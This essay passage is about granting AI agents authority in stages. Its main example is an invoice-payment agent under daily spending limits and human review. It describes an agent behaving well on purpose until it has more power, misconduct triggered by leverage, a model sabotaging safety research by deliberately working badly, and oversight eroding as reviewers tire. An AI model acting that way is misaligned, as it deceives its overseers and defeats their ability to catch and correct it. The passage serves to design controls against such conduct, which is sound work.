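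The invoice firm can mostly answer this objection by first running the agent on exported copies, without a login or a way to send messages, so that the agent cannot move money or contact anyone. It can still make a bad recommendation that a person follows, and the firm has to be willing to share the copies with the developer.

The objection is more serious for AI companies. A coding agent is of little use unless it can run code, and Anthropic needed trial use inside the company to complete its case for Mythos Preview. In such jobs, an organisation cannot finish assessing the agent before giving it any access, but it can work out beforehand how much harm the first access could do and keep that harm small.

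### Good conduct with little authority may not predict good conduct with more

An agent that has never been able to move money may have a good record only because it has had no chance to misuse any. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that in what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, the context that triggers misconduct could be that the model has the leverage to gain a lot from it.

The most troubling possibility is that an agent behaves well on purpose until it has more power. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid getting caught. The company thought this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, because it expected that a model attempting this would have slipped up at some point. METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth supports this judgement for early 2026. Both arguments will weaken as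 models improve, and METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop.

Staged access does not depend entirely on prediction, because the limit at each stage caps the possible daily loss even if the agent's earlier good conduct doesn't predict its later conduct. The size of each step matters because going straight from $5,000 a day to $100,000 multiplies that possible loss by 20. If the firm at most doubles the limit each time, it reaches $100,000 in five steps. Suppose the agent would misbehave once it could take $30,000 in a day. With doubling, the firm would discover this at a limit of $40,000 instead of $100,000, provided the reviewer notices.

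Granting authority in smaller steps doesn't protect a firm from an agent that waits until the final step to cause harm. The firm should therefore never give an agent enough authority to cause a loss the firm couldn't survive, however good the agent's record is.

The objection is weaker for ordinary mistakes. An agent that reads amounts correctly on 3,600 invoices will probably still do so once it can pay them, because the reading task has not changed. The trial should therefore include large invoices from the first day, even though the agent will not be able to pay them for months.

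### Reviewers grow less attentive

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. If the agent makes one wrong proposal in 2,000, a clerk who checks 40 a day will see one about every ten weeks. By then the clerk may be approving proposals without reading them. If the checks stopped only two in five wrong payments instead of four in five, the expected loss in the original example would triple from $6,000 to $18,000 a year with no change in the agent.

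Anthropic's own case has a similar weak point. It did not expect Mythos Preview to sabotage safety research by deliberately working badly, partly because staff did not yet trust Claude with any critical part of that research unless people reviewed the results. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists a related danger, that the work of groups of agents can overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene.

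The best reply is to measure reviewers' attention instead of assuming it. A manager could plant two false proposals a week, about a hundred a year, using accounts that the bank will refuse to pay. If reviewers catch 90, the firm can use that rate in its calculations. If they catch 40, it should lower the agent's limit until the reviews improve. Rotating reviewers or giving each of them fewer cases may also help. A clerk who studies the day's ten riskiest payments could well catch more than one who glances at all 40.

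Planted errors take time to write, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. The firm should therefore use software rather than people to enforce rules wherever possible. The bank's list of accounts, for example, works just as well late in the week, when reviewers may be tired. Reviewers are more useful for judgements that software can't make, such as whether the firm would ever buy the goods on an invoice.

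### When to refuse

A firm can deny an agent authority and still use it. Cuneo and colleagues treat reduced scope and a decision not to deploy as legitimate results of an assessment, and they would compare the agent with alternatives such as ordinary software or human staff. In the invoice example, saving an hour of work a day is worth only $10,000 a year. If the firm cannot show that the agent errs less than once in 1,200 invoices, it should limit the agent to making proposals, which may still save the clerk a lot of work.

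The firm should not give the agent the authority it originally planned, which had no daily limit and put the whole $3 million at risk. Testing can't rule out such a loss, and the firm doesn't need to risk it. If the bank will not enforce a daily limit, the firm can open a separate account without an overdraft, keep $100,000 in it and have a person top it up. If it can't do that either, the agent should not make payments.

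Some uses have no safe first stage. If even the smallest useful action could cause an irreversible disaster, the organisation cannot learn from a trial, because the first failure may be the one it was trying to prevent. A good test record is not enough in such a case, and the organisation should refuse to give the agent authority unless it has limits that hold whatever the agent does.

Refusal is also right when nobody can stop the agent in time, when nobody will answer for its actions, or when the people most likely to be harmed are outsiders who have not agreed to the risk and whom the organisation could not compensate. For example, the invoice firm may choose to risk $5,000 of its own money, but its suppliers have not agreed to any risk to their bank details.

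Refusing to give the agent authority also has risks, because the clerk who keeps the job will make mistakes and fall for some frauds. The firm should therefore check the standard it sets for the agent against the clerk's real record. If the clerk pays one invoice in 500 wrongly, an agent that pays one in 1,000 wrongly could be an improvement, as long as its mistakes are no larger and the firm can still stop it.
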